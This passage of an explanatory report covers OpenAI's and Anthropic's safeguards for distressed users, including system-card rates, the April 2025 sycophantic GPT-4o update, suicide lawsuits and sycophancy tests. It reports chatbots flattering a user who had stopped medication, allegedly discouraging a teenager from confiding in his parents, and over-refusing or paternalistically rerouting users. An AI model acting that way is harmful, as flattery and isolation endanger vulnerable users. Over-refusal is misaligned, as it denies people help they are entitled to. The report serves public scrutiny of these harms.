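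OpenAI also began estimating how often its models would break the rules in ordinary use. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), researchers had the new model rewrite the last answer in recent conversations, then graded the results. They estimated that about 10 in 100,000 answers would violate the policy on emotional reliance, and about 3 in 100,000 would violate the policy on mental health. These rates are low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with distress. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that only about 10 messages in 100,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, so 3 bad answers in 100,000 could be a large share of the relevant cases. The two estimates come from different models and methods, so the actual share is unknown.

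OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that disallowed mental-health answers would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. These rates are several times the GPT-5.4 estimate, but OpenAI substantially changed its method between the two estimates, so the difference does not show that the models had become worse.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) replaced not_unsafe with a "safe completion rate" and repeated the warning about older scores. Emotional reliance is one of its six tests for users under 18, and GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six. Searches up to early December 2026 found no system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the latest adult scores they found for all three areas were from August.

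The GPT-6 Astra card also covers self-harm conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI ran these tests with and without a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from separate conversations. A similar safeguard could help with emotional reliance, such as when a user opens a new chat every evening, but OpenAI describes these tests only for self-harm and violence.

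## Harms, lawsuits and criticism of OpenAI's safeguards

ChatGPT's behavior toward distressed users had been a public problem for six months when OpenAI released its October 2025 update. The problem began in April with a change to GPT-4o that the company had expected to be subtle.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. One user reported telling it they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

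OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy largely to the reward. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives 0.8 to an answer that urges the user to call a doctor and 0.3 to one that praises them, while the reward based on ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.9. The careful answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.42, if ratings make up a fifth of the total, but the flattering answer scores higher, 0.60 to 0.55, if they make up half.

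OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model generally looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI also disclosed that, as late as spring 2025, its research on emotional reliance was not part of the checks it used to decide whether to release a model. The company names no researchers, but Vallone said she led work on this subject.

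OpenAI promised that problems with a model's personality could block future launches, even if live trials went well. It said that people had only recently begun using ChatGPT so much for deeply personal advice, and that this use had not been a primary focus. But its safety report on GPT-4o had discussed emotional reliance the previous August.

### The Raine lawsuit and OpenAI's response

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Gizmodo reported that the Raines allege ChatGPT discouraged their son from telling them about his suicidal thoughts. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them because the company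 put engagement ahead of his safety, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI denied in November that ChatGPT had caused a teenager's suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It added that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT.

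The number of referrals does not settle the dispute, because a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still give dangerous answers at other moments. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so that ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but break its own rules many messages later. It also admitted that its filters had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less severe than it was. OpenAI did not say that either failure had occurred in Adam Raine's conversations.

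Ending such a conversation may not be safer, since it can leave a person alone when they most need help. The chatbot could instead continue while bringing in someone else, an approach OpenAI's next measures partly adopted. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI said that parents would soon be able to link their accounts to those of teenagers aged 13 or over, turn off ChatGPT's memory, and receive an alert if the system detected that their child was in acute distress.

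OpenAI planned to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. The company argued that deliberative alignment made these models follow safety rules more consistently. But in OpenAI's later mental-health tests, the reasoning version of GPT-5 did much worse than the updated default model.

Both measures depend on a detector picking up the distress, and the alerts also depend on a parent having linked the accounts. Parental controls do not help adults, and six of the seven users in the next group of lawsuits were adults.

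### Later lawsuits

Two legal organizations filed seven suits against OpenAI on 6 November 2025. Four of the users in these cases had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025).

In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought 12 cases, including the Raines', into one coordinated proceeding. It also paused the cases until they had a trial judge. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. A separate federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. In April, a federal judge refused to halt that case while a related state case continued, according to Daily Journal (2026).

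Florida then sued OpenAI, in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, so its public statements are now in dispute as well as ChatGPT's answers.

By December the California proceeding had grown to 33 cases, according to a local news report, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, plaintiffs must prove that a defective product caused harm, but not that its maker was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from those rules. The families argue that design choices, such as favoring emotional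 intimacy over safety, are defects in a product.

One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose father spoke to KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. The San Francisco Focal reports that he died in April 2026. His family alleges that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. The first suits largely concern GPT-4o, but these conversations took place months after the October update, so if the allegations are accurate, the newer safeguards failed too.

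A non-exhaustive search of court and news sources up to early December 2026 found no trial date or verdict in the Raine case. The coverage attributes the disputed decisions to OpenAI or its executives, not to Vallone.

### Who checks the safeguards

One criticism of OpenAI is that it evaluates its own safeguards. Three months after the April episode, four former US government technologists noted in the Georgetown brief that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

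OpenAI has since published far more, including test scores and ratings by outside clinicians, but it ran those checks itself. The April launch is a good reason to want checks run by others, because the model passed the company's tests despite a serious fault that none of them specifically measured.

An outside assessment also conflicts with the high reliability OpenAI reported for long conversations in October 2025. A month later, experts cited by the New York Times judged GPT-5 better at detecting mental-health problems but unable to pick up harmful patterns in long conversations. Gizmodo, which relayed the report, does not specify whether the experts meant the August or October version of the model.

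Anthropic has built a test that outsiders can run on any company's model. One model plays a user through dozens of exchanges with the model being tested, and another model grades the conversation. In November 2025, Anthropic used Petri, the public version of this test, to compare leading models for sycophancy, and its own Claude 4.5 models did best. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so its result warrants the same caution as OpenAI's scores, but other researchers can repeat the comparison because Petri is free. The comparison measured sycophancy, so it doesn't show how well ChatGPT responds to someone who is suicidal.

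The lawsuits might show what OpenAI's internal tests found before each launch. In their request to coordinate the cases, the plaintiffs told the San Francisco Superior Court that they expected to review terabytes of electronic data and question company witnesses under oath.

### Growth targets

Another objection is that OpenAI profits from the habits its safeguards are meant to discourage. Gizmodo, citing the New York Times investigation, reported that before a model's release, staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, but the company decided that performance metrics mattered more. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in spring 2024, told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

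The Times also reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He set out goals to raise the number of daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Around the same time, chief executive Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would relax some restrictions, give ChatGPT more personality and allow erotica for verified adults.

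OpenAI says it does not try to hold people's attention, and wrote in August 2025 that it cared more about being helpful than about time spent or clicks. A target for daily users is compatible with this, because someone who opens ChatGPT for two minutes to find a recipe counts as much as someone who talks to it all night. But the target still rewards habitual use. For example, a man who discusses the office playlist with ChatGPT every evening is a daily user, and OpenAI may lose him as one if ChatGPT persuades him to call his brother instead.

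Losing every user like him would have little effect on OpenAI's 5 percent target, because few users show signs of emotional reliance by the company's October estimate. The greater risk is that OpenAI, in trying to please everyone else, will make the chatbot warmer and more agreeable for all users, including the few who are vulnerable to it.

The April episode is better evidence of this risk than the target is, because OpenAI admits that it let users' approval outweigh its testers' doubts. On the other side, the Times reported that the company hired a full-time psychiatrist in March 2025, before the April update and the Raine lawsuit, and later sped up its work on tests for sycophancy.

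### Warmth and reliance

Some critics object to ChatGPT's caring manner itself. In their memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependency by making it remember intimate details, imitate human mannerisms, affirm users' emotions, prolong conversations and be constantly available. On this view, a sympathetic reply to a lonely user contributes to dependency even if it also recommends calling a friend.

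OpenAI's trial with MIT gives this argument little support, because the more engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes. But daily use was light, and the trial did not test the effects of memory or follow-up questions.

Anthropic's research on "disempowerment" suggests how reliance could grow without anyone intending it. The term covers cases in which a chatbot's influence makes people's beliefs less accurate, or leads them to judge or act against their own values. Researchers used a model to classify each conversation's potential for disempowerment and checked its classifications against human labels. They found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential.

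Users gave lower ratings than usual when they appeared to have acted on the chatbot's value judgments or sent messages it had written for them. Some wrote that they regretted it instantly. But people who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations favorably. Users who leave ratings may not be typical, but the pattern suggests that a company training on immediate ratings could reward answers people later regret, and that someone with a delusion may never give the negative feedback that would correct the model.

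In the same study, users usually asked for these answers, with questions like "what should I do?", and accepted them with little resistance, which complicates the charge of manipulation. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but will not be enough. A model policy would also have to cover honest, well-meant advice to someone who has stopped making decisions alone.

### Complaints that the safeguards go too far

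Many users have complained of the opposite problem. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less personable GPT-5 in August 2025, users revolted, as Gizmodo put it. Turley's remark that the safer chatbot was not connecting with people may reflect commercial pressure, but it also matches those users' complaints.

Switching models is especially open to the charge of paternalism because it overrides an adult's choice of model. Suppose a woman planning a memorial mentions that her father died by suicide twenty years ago. If the detector misclassifies this as a crisis, another model with a different tone may take over and offer her a hotline. Detectors for rare events produce many such false alarms, so most of the people they redirect may not be in danger.

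The users' complaints don't prove that the warmer model was better for them. People also liked the April update, and OpenAI concluded from that episode that it was responsible for interpreting feedback correctly. But a person who finds the chatbot cold may stop confiding in it without confiding in anyone else, and OpenAI's October scores don't measure this.

Anthropic faced the same trade-off with its own models. It gave them real conversations in which older versions of Claude may have been sycophantic and measured how often the new models changed course. Haiku 4.5 did so 37 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5 percent and Opus 4.5 10 percent. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, but found that this could feel excessive to users and reduced it in Opus. Anthropic did not select the conversations for bad answers, so some may have needed no correction, and a model that didn't change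 course did not necessarily fail.

### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic published these results in a December 2025 account of its safeguards, before Vallone joined the company. Neither that account nor the disempowerment study names her.

Anthropic's safeguards resemble OpenAI's in many ways. The company trains Claude to respond with compassion and point people toward human support. A separate classifier looks for signs of suicide risk and displays a banner with sources of help, drawn from a network of helplines in more than 170 countries. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, whereas OpenAI accepts teenagers and offers parental controls.

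The December account reports the share of appropriate responses on three kinds of test about suicide and self-harm. All three models tested are now out of date.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message showing clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversation begun by an older model | 36% | 73% | 91% |

On single messages, Opus 4.1 did almost as well as its successor, but it responded badly in 44 percent of the longer scenarios. These figures support OpenAI's warning about long conversations and show that single-message tests can miss problems that appear in longer ones. Anthropic also measured one form of overreach, the refusal of harmless requests on these subjects, such as questions about research on suicide prevention. Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075 percent of them. That figure doesn't count answers that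 were merely cold or preachy, though the longer tests do check whether Claude offers resources "without being overbearing".

For the disempowerment study, Anthropic analyzed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It found severe attachment, such as treating Claude as a romantic partner, in about 1 in 1,200 conversations and severe reliance or dependency in about 1 in 2,500.

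These rates, about 0.08 and 0.04 percent, can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.15 percent for emotional reliance, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted people. Suppose 1,000 people each have 20 conversations in a week. At a rate of 1 in 1,200, about 17 of those 20,000 conversations would show severe attachment. They could come from 17 different people (1.7 percent of users) or all from one person (0.1 percent).

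OpenAI's per-message rate of 0.03 percent is also hard to compare, because one conversation can contain hundreds of messages. The companies also set different thresholds. OpenAI counted possible signs of emotional reliance, while Anthropic's figures cover only severe cases. Mild attachment was about eight times as common as severe cases. Anthropic's reliance category also includes people who depend on Claude for everyday tasks, even without an emotional bond.

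Anthropic suggests studying users over time, partly because its safeguards still work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop across them.
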